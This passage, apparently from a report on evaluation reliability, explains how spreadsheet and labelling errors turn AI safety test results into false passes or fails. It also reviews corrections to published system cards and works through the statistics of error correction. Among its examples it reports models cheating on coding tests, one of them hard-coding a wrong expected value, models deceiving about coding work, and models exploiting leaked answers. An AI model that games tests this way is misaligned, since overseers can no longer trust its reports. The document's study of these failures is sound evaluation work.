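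An ad hoc log with 400 rows won't reach a size limit, but it can lose rows in other ways. Testers often export answers from one tool as a text file, with one row per line and commas between columns, and then open the file in a spreadsheet. If either program mishandles line breaks or quotation marks inside an answer, that row can split or merge with the next one. A tester who copies from a filtered table may copy only the visible rows. Suppose 350 of the 400 rows arrive, and five of the eight harmful answers are among the missing 50. J2 divides by the number of labels it finds, so the numerator and denominator both shrink. The result is three out of 350, or 0.9%, which looks normal, and the model passes.

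Crashed runs cause a related problem. If the connection fails, there is no answer to label, and the tester has to decide what to put in column G. COUNTA, which J2 uses to count the runs, skips empty cells but includes cells that say "error". Suppose 100 runs crash and the model gives four harmful answers in the other 300. If the tester leaves the crashed runs empty, J2 gives four out of 300, or 1.3%, and the model fails. If the tester enters "error", J2 gives four out of 400, or exactly 1%, and the model passes. A tester could honestly choose either entry, and "error" is the more informative one.

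Leaving the cells for crashed runs empty gives the right percentage of the answers received, but those answers may be a biased sample. If the runs crashed because long answers hit a time limit, the log may contain the short refusals but not the detailed instructions. A team can also avoid COUNTA by typing the number of requests into the formula, as in `=J1/400`. The denominator then doesn't depend on how testers mark a crash, but every blank counts as a safe answer.

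### From the labels to a percentage

Suppose the team writes the formulas in J1 and J2 after 300 requests, when the model has given three harmful answers. Both formulas cover rows 2 to 301, so J1 gives a count of 3 and J2 gives a rate of 1%, which is a pass. The team then adds 100 harder requests below those rows, and the model gives five more harmful answers. A spreadsheet generally widens a formula's range when someone inserts rows in the middle of it, but not when someone types below the end, so J1 still gives 3 and J2 still gives 1%. The program flags no error because both formulas are correct for the first 300 requests.

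Copying a formula can spread an omission. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018), a paper about a tool that searches for formula errors, shows a spreadsheet with a column of six totals. The first adds up all the weeks, but the five below it leave out Week 4. Because those five match, a reader who compares neighbouring formulas could easily mistake the correct one for the error.

The best-known example of a formula range that was too short comes from the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In 2010 they reported that economic growth falls sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of a country's annual output, and governments cited the finding to support spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin later obtained the spreadsheet and found that the formula for average growth left out five countries, as Thorne and Collins recount. The average looked ordinary, and readers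 of the paper could not see which rows it covered.

The spreadsheet range accounts for only a small part of the finding, though people often tell the story as if it produced all of it. Reinhart and Rogoff had reported average growth of −0.1% for the most indebted countries. Herndon and his coauthors calculated 2.2%, and attributed about 0.3 percentage points of the difference to the range. Most of the rest came from decisions about which years to include and how much weight to give each country, which are disputes over method that a correct spreadsheet would not have settled. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but stood by their broader argument that high debt goes with slower growth.

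A formula can also cover the right cells but calculate the wrong thing. JPMorgan's investment office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades known as the "London Whale". Early that year it had adopted a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period under normal conditions. One step was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the step gave half the intended value and made prices seem less volatile than they were.

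Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's own inquiry, which found that staff running the model had to copy and paste data by hand through a series of Excel spreadsheets. According to Thorne and Collins, the inquiry also found that the bank had approved the model under pressure and given it too few resources. The error understated the measured risk, but the inquiry could not establish by exactly how much, because it was unclear whether every calculation had used the faulty step. The loss came from the traders' positions, although a higher risk figure might have led managers to cut them sooner.

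The same kind of logic error could occur in a single cell of the example log. If the sheet holds 400 requests for each of two models, and the formula in J2 divides one model's eight harmful answers by all 800 labels, the result is 1%, a believable rate, instead of the correct 2%.

The last mechanism in this group is a formula replaced by a fixed number. Suppose that when the log has 300 requests and a rate of 1%, someone preparing a slide pastes the value 1% over the formula in J2 to fix its appearance. When the team adds the next 100 requests, J1 may update correctly to 8, but J2 stays at 1% and J3 still shows a pass. J2 looks the same as before, so only someone who clicks on it will see a number instead of a formula.

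Panko calls this overwriting and counts it among the errors that the 1996 scheme missed because its authors had not studied spreadsheets in continuing use. A number typed inside a formula, such as the 400 in `=J1/400`, is a milder version, correct until the number of requests changes. In an experiment he cites, students who had typed numbers into their formulas made more errors when they later had to change the assumptions. Thorne and Collins include the case of a South African pension fund where a number fixed this way reportedly led to substantial overpayments for several years.

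### How eight harmful answers become four

In the example with 400 requests, the model gives eight harmful answers, twice as many as the pass rule allows. This time, assume that several people share the labelling and recognise all eight as harmful. Before the last day of testing, they agree to use the label "unsafe", and someone changes J1 to count that word, but nobody reviews the earlier rows.

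| Content of the label cell | Harmful answers | Included in the count of "unsafe" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 4 | 4 | The whole text matches |
| unsafe, followed by a space | 1 | 0 | The cell has one character too many |
| FAIL | 1 | 0 | Different word |
| harmful | 1 | 0 | Different word |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | A bad paste removed the label |

Each of these entries has an ordinary explanation. The label "harmful" belongs to request 137, which a colleague judged before the change. One grader had used "FAIL" on a previous project. A phone keyboard added the extra space after completing the word. The blank appeared when someone pasted a block of labels and an empty cell replaced a full one. Someone reading down the column would understand every label except the missing one, and would not see the extra space.

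When its criterion is a plain word, COUNTIF counts only the cells whose entire content matches that word. It ignores capitalization, so it treats "Unsafe" and "UNSAFE" as the same, but an extra space or a synonym prevents a match. It skips cells that don't match and shows no error message.

The team has also replaced COUNTA in J2 with the number of requests it sent, so the formulas now read:

```
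J1:  =COUNTIF(G2:G401,"unsafe")       gives 4
J2:  =J1/400                          gives 0.01, or 1%
J3:  =IF(J2<=0.01,"pass","fail")      gives pass
```

This is a false pass. The graders caught all eight harmful answers, but the count treats four of them as safe, a miss rate of 50%. The mismatches come from details as small as a single space or one grader's habit of writing "FAIL". Counting any one of those four answers as harmful would have changed the verdict, because five out of 400 is 1.25%.

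A looser criterion helps only in part. In COUNTIF, an asterisk matches any characters, so `"unsafe*"` would also count the label with the extra space and give 5, which is a fail, but it would still miss the other three. The criterion `"*safe"` would be much worse because it matches both "safe" and "unsafe" and would count nearly every row in the log.

The blank label can also change the denominator. The original formula in J2 divides by COUNTA, which would skip the empty cell and return 399. Four out of 399 is 1.0025%, just over the limit, so J3 would show a fail even though J2, rounded to a whole percentage, would still display 1%. The verdict would be right, but only because the missing label happened to offset part of the miscount. If the bad paste had left a space in the cell instead of nothing, the cell would still look empty, but COUNTA would return 400 and the model would pass.

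## Which published AI safety results have had to be corrected?

AI developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Several of these cards have needed corrections. The cards mostly cover formal evaluations run with software, so they can't show how often hand-kept logs contain errors. But unlike the error rates from business and medicine, they are evidence from AI evaluation itself, and one correction reversed a ranking.

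### How Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 changed places

In May 2025 Anthropic released the language models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their *System Card* (2025) includes a test of how often they cheated on programming tasks with no honest solution. The testers hid an obstacle in each task, such as a bug in one of the automatic tests that the finished code had to pass. A model could report the problem or write code that passed the test without doing the job.

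One task was to write a function that calculates integrals. The correct answer to one of its tests is about 0.843, but the test expected 0.153. With no further instructions, Opus 4 wrote correct code and then added a special case to return the wrong value the test expected. When the request also included instructions not to write code around particular tests and to report any incorrect ones, Opus 4 added no special case and reported the faulty test.

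A classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, labeled each attempt as cheating or not. The table gives the share of attempts in which the models cheated.

| Model | Without the extra instructions | With them, as first published | With them, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 10% | 7% |

In the first figures, Opus 4 cheated half as often as Sonnet 4 when told not to, but in the corrected figures it cheated nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4. Both still did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that cheated in about 80% of attempts with or without the instructions.

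In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the change to an error in the original number for Opus 4 but does not describe it. It may have been a recording error, such as a number copied from the wrong row, or a fault in the classifier. The rates without the extra instructions also moved slightly because Anthropic enlarged the sample. It is unclear whether the larger sample also explains Sonnet 4's change from 10% to 7%.

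The corrected rates first appeared on 5 August 2025 in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic updated the original card on 2 September. During those four weeks, anyone who read only the original card would have seen the wrong ranking.

The September update changed the numbers in the table but not the caption below it. There, Anthropic still ranks Opus 4 first when the models have the extra instructions, and suggests that it may be "more steerable" than Sonnet 4. The caption also credits the instructions with reducing cheating by more than nine times for Opus 4 and by 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Those ratios fit the old figures, since nine times 5% and 4.5 times 10% both give 45%, a little below the 51% in the new table. The corrected figures give very different ratios:

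```
Opus 4:     51 / 19 = 2.7
Sonnet 4:   51 / 7  = 7.3
```

The instructions therefore worked much better on Sonnet 4, the opposite of what the caption implies. Because the ratios were written as text rather than calculated by a spreadsheet formula, they did not update when the rates changed. The addendum also has a faulty caption, in which Anthropic describes Sonnet 4 as the model least prone to cheating in all categories. In one of the company's training environments, however, Sonnet 4 cheated 13% of the time and Opus 4.1 cheated 10% of the time.

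The wrong rate probably did not affect the release. Anthropic's policy ties the safeguards for a new model to its ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and work autonomously, not to whether it cheats on programming tasks. The error mattered more to customers, who might have chosen Opus 4 as a coding assistant because it appeared to obey an instruction not to cheat.

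The addendum also corrects a test that bore more directly on the release decision. The test measures whether a model can get around the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. Anthropic found that the May card had shown the wrong scores for two of the five criteria, but it doesn't list the old and new values. In the corrected chart, both Opus models are still far from reliably meeting those two criteria, and a model must meet all five to evade the screening. Anthropic had also released Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards as a precaution, so the correction gives no reason to think that the safeguards were too weak. The changelog in the September version of the May card omits this correction.

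### Charts, names and summaries

Sometimes a correct result is misreported. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart showed a rate of 50.0% for "coding deception". OpenAI later gave the figure as 16.5%. The test resembles Anthropic's. The model receives a programming task that it can't complete, for example because it has no network access, and a grader checks whether its answer misrepresents what it did.

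OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, gives a deception rate of 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for its predecessor, o3. A chart summarizing the results made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, when it was only about a third as deceptive. Because the system card had the right number, this was a recording error in the chart and not a problem with the test.

Two charts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview are probably labeled as the opposite of what they measure. The first, captioned "Dishonesty rate", shows how models responded to questions with false premises, such as questions about nonexistent research. A reader who checked the card with an AI model's help pointed out that Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%. But Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the model most likely to challenge a false premise in the text below the chart.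 If the bars show honest answers, its dishonesty rate was 20%.

The reader found the same contradiction in a chart of hallucination rates, or how often models made things up when they lacked a tool or some information. The bars show a much higher rate for Mythos Preview than for the other models, while the text describes its rate as the lowest. The text is more likely to be right. Anthropic chose prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate, so Opus 4.6 should have had an unusually high rate. Both captions are still in the version of 8 April 2026, a day after the card's publication.

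That version did correct other mistakes. Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from Opus 4.6. Comparing totals would not have exposed this error, because a misattributed quotation does not change any number. Someone had to trace the quotation to its original conversation. Anthropic also fixed two model names and updated its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report.

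Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also needed corrections to model names. A changelog entry of 11 June lists figures in three sections that had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable". The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. They score similarly on tasks that do not trigger the safeguards, so the mix-up may have made little difference to readers. The same entry also corrects the effort setting at which Fable 5 achieved its best result in a business simulation, from "max" to "high".

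A second entry, dated 25 June, concerns the card's main safety conclusion. In the 11 June executive summary, Anthropic described the alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low". Anthropic had described it as "very low" in the full assessment in the body of the card, and the later summary matches that assessment.

"Low" and "very low" are separate ratings. The June summary mistakenly gave the risk as "low", so someone who read only the summary would have thought the model riskier than Anthropic believed it to be. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did assess the risk as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

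The 25 June entry also withdraws a description of how Anthropic had graded BenchCAD, one of its tests of how well models work with images. The description included a grading change that the published runs did not yet use. The scores may have been correct, but anyone who tried to reproduce them from the description would have used the wrong method.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally summarised a commitment to publish a report on the risk of sabotage as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The commitment covered only future *frontier* models, meaning the most advanced ones. Anthropic added the missing word four days after its first round of corrections.

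### Mistakes in the data and the analysis

In November 2025 Anthropic replaced a chart in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 because the chart showed scores from the wrong test set. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles. The chart showed scores on the public test puzzles instead of a semi-private set kept back for scoring.

The same changelog entry also corrects how the model was trained. Anthropic had reported training Opus 4.5 only on the benchmark's public training puzzles, but it had mixed those with the public test puzzles and divided them again. The first chart may therefore have included puzzles that the model had been trained on. The entry does not give the old scores, so the size of any advantage is unknown. The puzzles measure ability, not safety, but Anthropic uses some ability tests in its safety assessments.

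Another correction to that card fixed only a typing error, but the error was in a section that mattered for the release. Anthropic had surveyed 18 employees who used Opus 4.5 heavily. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher, and the company used this result when it decided which safeguards the model needed. The section referred at one point to the ability of "Claude Opus 4" instead of Opus 4.5, though the context probably made the meaning clear.

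The corrections to the Opus 4.6 scores have a different cause. In some web-search tests, the model had found leaked answers or other unintended solutions, and Anthropic's software missed a few of these cases until it was improved. Under the definition used here, these are grading errors because the software misjudged what the model had done.

Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, by different methods. For the model working alone, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of models, the software flagged 11 answers, so Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight of the new answers were correct and three were wrong, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

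Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points only because of the choice of method. If three answers are worth 0.24 points, 11 are worth 0.88, and marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the team's score to about 85.9%. Either method is defensible, and the difference is small here. But when a safety test score is close to the limit, the choice could decide whether the model passes, so a team should record which method it used.

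METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had to correct a mistake in its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The mistake was in the regularization, an adjustment that keeps the curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

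Like a logic error in a spreadsheet formula, one such mistake can affect many models at once, even if every run is scored correctly. This one made models look more capable than METR's data supported. Overstating capability is the more cautious error in a safety assessment, but it would mislead anyone forecasting how fast AI is improving.

### Changes around the launch of GPT-6 Astra

Published figures for the same model can differ without either being wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of requests that violated its usage policy. In August it reported 97.27%, a rise in harmful answers from 1.6% to 2.7%. Between the two tests, the company added topics, replaced some requests and dropped every language except English. Similarly, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from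 the figures published at launch.

It is harder to interpret the changes OpenAI made when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several results had changed, some twice.

| Test | Model | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
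| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

In the first version, Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor, and in the second, about a fifth as often. The temporary mathematics scores also widened Astra's lead over both other models. But some changes helped competitors, raising two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

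OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points". It said results depend on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect how the available model performs. It was considering changing GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score from 11.5% back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

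Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because many of these details are still shifting in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more critical, pointing out that a company can rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also noted that the system card gives almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

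The number of questions in the test would help in judging OpenAI's explanation. If the test had 300 questions, two independent runs of the same model could give 4.2% and 2% by chance. With 5,000 questions, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance and would need another explanation, such as a different setting or model version.

The article doesn't establish that anyone recorded a result wrongly, but the ExploitBench case shows why the settings belong next to the score. Both 5.5% and 11.5% may be accurate, each at a different reasoning level, and a reader who doesn't know the level behind each score can't tell which one applies to the product on sale.

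### Could these errors have affected a release?

The table lists the main corrections, along with the apparent errors in the Mythos Preview charts and the unexplained changes for Astra. A dash means the cause, direction or means of discovery is unknown.

| Published result | Mechanism | Effect of the original version | How it came to light | Could a release decision have depended on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
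| Cheating by Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | — | Opus 4 looked better, Sonnet 4 worse | Anthropic found it | Unlikely, as cheating did not determine the safeguards |
| DNA screening scores, Claude 4 models | Wrong scores shown | — | Anthropic found it | Possibly, as the test covers biological risk |
| GPT-5 coding deception | Wrong number on a chart | Looked more deceptive | — | Unlikely, as the system card had the right rate |
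| Mythos Preview honesty and hallucination charts | Labels apparently reversed | Looked less honest | A reader noticed | Unlikely, as cyber abilities led Anthropic to restrict the model |
| Mythos Preview quotation | Wrong model | — | — | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 figures | Wrong model name | — | — | Unlikely, as these were ability tests |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alignment risk | Summary differed from the body | Looked riskier | — | Only if someone relied on the summary |
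| Opus 4.5 puzzle scores | Wrong test set | — | — | Unlikely |
| Opus 4.6 search scores | Software missed cheating | Looked slightly more capable | Better detection software | No, the changes were too small |
| METR time horizons | Mistake in the statistical analysis | Looked more capable | — | Possibly, if a developer used the estimates |
| GPT-6 Astra launch figures | No error established | Mixed | A journalist compared archived copies | Unlikely, as the launch was under way |

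No correction in the table is known to have changed a release decision. The people who make those decisions usually have other documents. At Anthropic, for example, the staff who tested Opus 4 wrote an internal report, a second team reviewed it, and the report and the review went to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy. A mistake in the underlying results could have appeared in both the internal report and the public card, while a mistake made in preparing the card would not have been in the report. The published corrections rarely give enough detail to tell which kind of mistake occurred.

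An ad hoc evaluation offers less protection against such errors, because the decision-maker may read only a short summary. A wrong number or word in that summary could determine the decision, even though similar errors did little harm in these published cases.

### Errors that leave no trace

Most of the corrections in the table come from Anthropic, largely because it prints a dated changelog at the front of its system cards. The number of corrections is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers. A company that replaces a number without announcing it, or never rechecks its results, will appear to have made fewer mistakes. Long reports also have more room for error, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long.

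A changelog can also be incomplete, as the missing DNA screening correction shows. A journalist found the changes to the Astra announcement by comparing several copies that a web archive had saved within a few hours. Chen told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

Nobody appears to have estimated how many errors remain in published AI safety results. That would require recalculating a random sample of figures from the transcripts, which outsiders seldom have. Without such a study, the corrections can show which kinds of error occur, but not what share of results is wrong.

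Even less is known about corrections to ad hoc logs, which normally have no changelog. A tester who notices a wrong label overwrites it. The software may keep earlier versions of the file, but nobody has a reason to publish them, and a message that already reported "1% harmful, pass" stays uncorrected unless someone sends a follow-up.

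## When does a recording error reverse a pass or fail?

A recording error reverses a verdict only if it moves the count of harmful answers across the limit in the pass rule. In the example with 400 requests, the limit is four. The risk of a reversal depends on how far the true count is from four, and on whether errors happen one at a time or all together.

The 1% error rates used below are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works, and not measurements from safety logs.

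### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A harmful answer enters the count with probability 1 − *m*, and a safe answer enters it by mistake with probability *f*. The share of answers that the log shows as harmful, *q*, is on average:

```
q = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f
```

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the error in the recorded rate:

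```
q - p = (1 - p)f - pm
```

False alarms raise the recorded rate and misses lower it, but false alarms have a much larger effect when harmful answers are rare. If 0.5% of the answers are harmful, only that 0.5% can be missed, while the other 99.5% can become false alarms. A change of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate *f* therefore moves the recorded rate 199 times as far as the same change in the miss rate *m*.

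The two kinds of error cancel out when *p* equals *f*/(*m* + *f*). Below that value, the recorded rate is too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. In its example, the grader accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, so it overstates accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%. In a safety log with equal miss and false-alarm rates, the threshold is 50%, far above the harmful rate of any model a team would consider releasing.

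A measured example from AI evaluation concerns a grader's misjudgements rather than recording errors. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had GPT-5 grade 1,250 answers in four categories of harm, for a total of 5,000 decisions. Human annotators had found harm in 146 of these, or 2.9%. GPT-5 missed 76 of the 146, more than half, but also raised 233 false alarms. It therefore reported 303 harmful cases, or 6.1%, which made the models look about twice as harmful as they were.

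Recent models give harmful answers so rarely that even a low rate of recording errors can produce more errors than there are harmful answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 answered 98.76% of violating requests harmlessly, which leaves 1.24% harmful. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the card for a later model, gives 99.78%, which leaves 0.22%. If someone had logged the later model's answers by hand and recorded 1% of harmless answers as harmful and 1% of harmful answers as harmless, its recorded harmful rate would have been about 1.2%, nearly the same as the rate reported for Opus 4.1.

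### Two harmful answers or eight

Suppose first that the model gives two harmful answers to the 400 requests and should pass. The tester judges every answer correctly but enters the wrong label 1% of the time, in either direction and independently from row to row. On average, the log will label as harmful 1.98 of the two harmful answers and 3.98 of the 398 safe ones (false alarms), or about six in total. The model passes if the log has no more than two false alarms, or three if one harmful answer is also logged as safe. By the binomial formula, that happens 24% of the time, so the model fails about three times in four.

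Now suppose the model gives eight harmful answers and should fail. For a false pass, the tester must miss at least four of them, which happens about once in 1.5 million logs. The tester must also raise almost no false alarms, since each one offsets a miss in the recorded total. The chance of a false pass is therefore about one in 70 million.

The table gives the results for other true counts. The last column assumes that the tester never raises a false alarm.

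| Harmful answers given | Correct verdict | Average number in the log | Chance of a wrong verdict, 1% slips both ways | Chance of a wrong verdict, 1% misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | 4.0 | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | pass | 6.0 | 76% | 0 |
| 4 | pass | 7.9 | 98% | 0 |
| 5 | fail | 8.9 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 8 | fail | 11.8 | about 1 in 70 million | about 1 in 1.5 million |

Scattered recording errors would cause even a model that never gives a harmful answer to fail more than a third of the time. These errors therefore mainly make safe models fail, and they delay the teams that have to investigate the false failures.

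The 1% rate may be too high for typing a label. Garza and colleagues found a 0.29% error rate for single data entry in clinical trials. If that rate applied in both directions, the model with two harmful answers would fail 11% of the time instead of 76%. The rate for abstracting medical records, 6.57%, is a more pessimistic estimate of how often testers miss harmful answers when answers are long. If they missed that many and raised no false alarms, the model with eight harmful answers would pass only about once in a thousand logs. A model with five would pass 29% of the time, because a single miss is enough for it to pass.

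### When errors share a cause

All of these probabilities assume that recording errors are independent. Two teams might each test a model that gives eight harmful answers, and each miss 1% of them on average. On the first team, each harmful answer has an independent 1% chance of being missed. On the second, 99 logs out of 100 are perfect, and in the remaining one the formula counts the wrong word and finds no harmful answers. If neither team records a harmless answer as harmful, the first gets a false pass once in 1.5 million logs, and the second once in 100.

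A shared cause can reverse the result even if it affects only part of the log. If one grader labels four of the eight harmful answers with a word that the COUNTIF formula doesn't count, the model passes. A dropped block of rows, or a paste that cuts off every long answer, can have the same effect.

We assumed that 1% to 3% of untested formulas contain an error, based on business spreadsheets and laboratory studies. Most of those errors would not hide the harmful answers that decide the result. But even if only one faulty formula in ten hid four harmful answers, the chance of a false pass would be at least one in 1,000, about 70,000 times the chance from independent slips.

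Claude Opus 4's cheating rate was corrected from 5% to 19%. Scattered misses would have had to affect nearly three-quarters of the cheating attempts to cause an error that large, so a single fault is much more plausible.

Errors with a shared cause are therefore the main source of false passes, except when the true count is just above the limit. They can also produce a false fail, for example if someone fills a block of empty cells with "harmful". A low average error rate gives little protection against either. A team that estimates its error rate from a few dozen ordinary rows will probably miss the rare fault that affects many rows at once.

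### A log with no failures

Some pass rules allow no harmful answers. If the model's long-run rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance that *n* independent requests produce none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at 299 requests. A correct log of 299 requests with no harmful answers therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a harmful rate below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same minimum and notes that several public safety benchmarks are large enough to meet it.

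Medicine has a shortcut for this calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications in *n* patients that the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 299 requests, this gives 1.0%.

If one of the 299 answers was harmful but the tester recorded it as safe, the correct upper bound is about 1.6%, not 1%. To support a rate below 1% with one failure in the log, the team would have needed 473 requests, 174 more than it ran.

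False alarms can also reverse a result. If testers mislabel 1% of safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model will produce a clean log of 299 requests only 5% of the time. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has the same chance of a clean log when every answer is labeled correctly, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

According to METR, measuring how long a task a model can complete with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, and label noise far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken or mislabelled, even a perfect model could score only 98%, and no model would appear to reach 99% at any length. Stricter standards make this harder, and showing that a model meets a safety limit of 0.1%, as in AILuminate's top grade, would take almost 3,000 requests without a failure. Recording errors at the single-entry rate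 from clinical trials would add about nine false alarms to a log of that size.

The rule also assumes that the requests are independent. Testers often write many requests from one template, and a model that refuses the first version is likely to refuse the others. Kaur illustrates the effect with groups of ten similar requests whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1. The 299 requests would then give about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

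A log must also make clear what was counted. Kaur's example is the card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. According to the card, four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced only one, the rate per response was 0.24%. The model would then fail a 1% limit on prompts but pass a 1% limit on responses.

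### Correcting the recorded rate

If a team knows its miss and false-alarm rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

```
p = (q - f) / (1 - m - f)
```

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Suppose that the log shows six harmful answers among 400, so *q* is 1.5%, and that both error rates are 1%:

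```
p = (0.015 - 0.01) / (1 - 0.01 - 0.01) = 0.0051
```

The corrected rate is 0.51%, or about two harmful answers, the number the model in the first case gave. The correction recovers the right number here because six is the average count for that model. The count varies from log to log, and the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

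The problem is that the correction subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the log had shown three harmful answers instead of six, *q* would be 0.75%, less than the false-alarm rate *f*, and the corrected rate would be −0.26%. The result also depends heavily on the value assumed for *f*. With six recorded failures and a miss rate of 1%, an *f* of 0.5% gives a corrected rate of 1.02%, which is just over the limit and so a fail, while an *f* of 1.5% gives zero, a perfect score.

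Someone would have to check almost 1,600 safe answers to estimate a false-alarm rate *f* of 1% with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. The log has only 400 answers, so rereading all of them would be easier.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, includes an example from an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the researchers took from another study in which one of 32 uninfected people tested positive. Their worked calculation contains a small recording error, with 31 in a denominator where the data table has 13, but the result is the one that 13 gives.

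Correcting for grading errors can also produce negative rates in studies of AI output. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judged whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of one error rate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a grader with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the recorded rate is lower than that. This convention is common, but it would be dangerous in a safety report because a reader could take a zero from a failed correction as evidence that the model gave no harmful answers.

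When the log shows no failures, neither the correction nor any other adjustment to the count can recover those that were missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

Another option is to adjust the limit instead of the recorded rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the rate that an imperfect grader would report for a model exactly at the true limit. With a limit of 1% and a 1% slip rate each way, that rate is 1.98%, so a model could pass with up to seven recorded failures in a log of 400 requests. The model with two harmful answers would then pass 79% of the time instead of 24%. But a model with five harmful answers, which should fail, would also pass about one time in four.

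To avoid such false passes, Feng and colleagues tighten the new limit by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty in the error rates. Their simulations combined 10,000 machine labels with 100 human ones. All the practical methods performed worse than a version given the grader's exact error rates.

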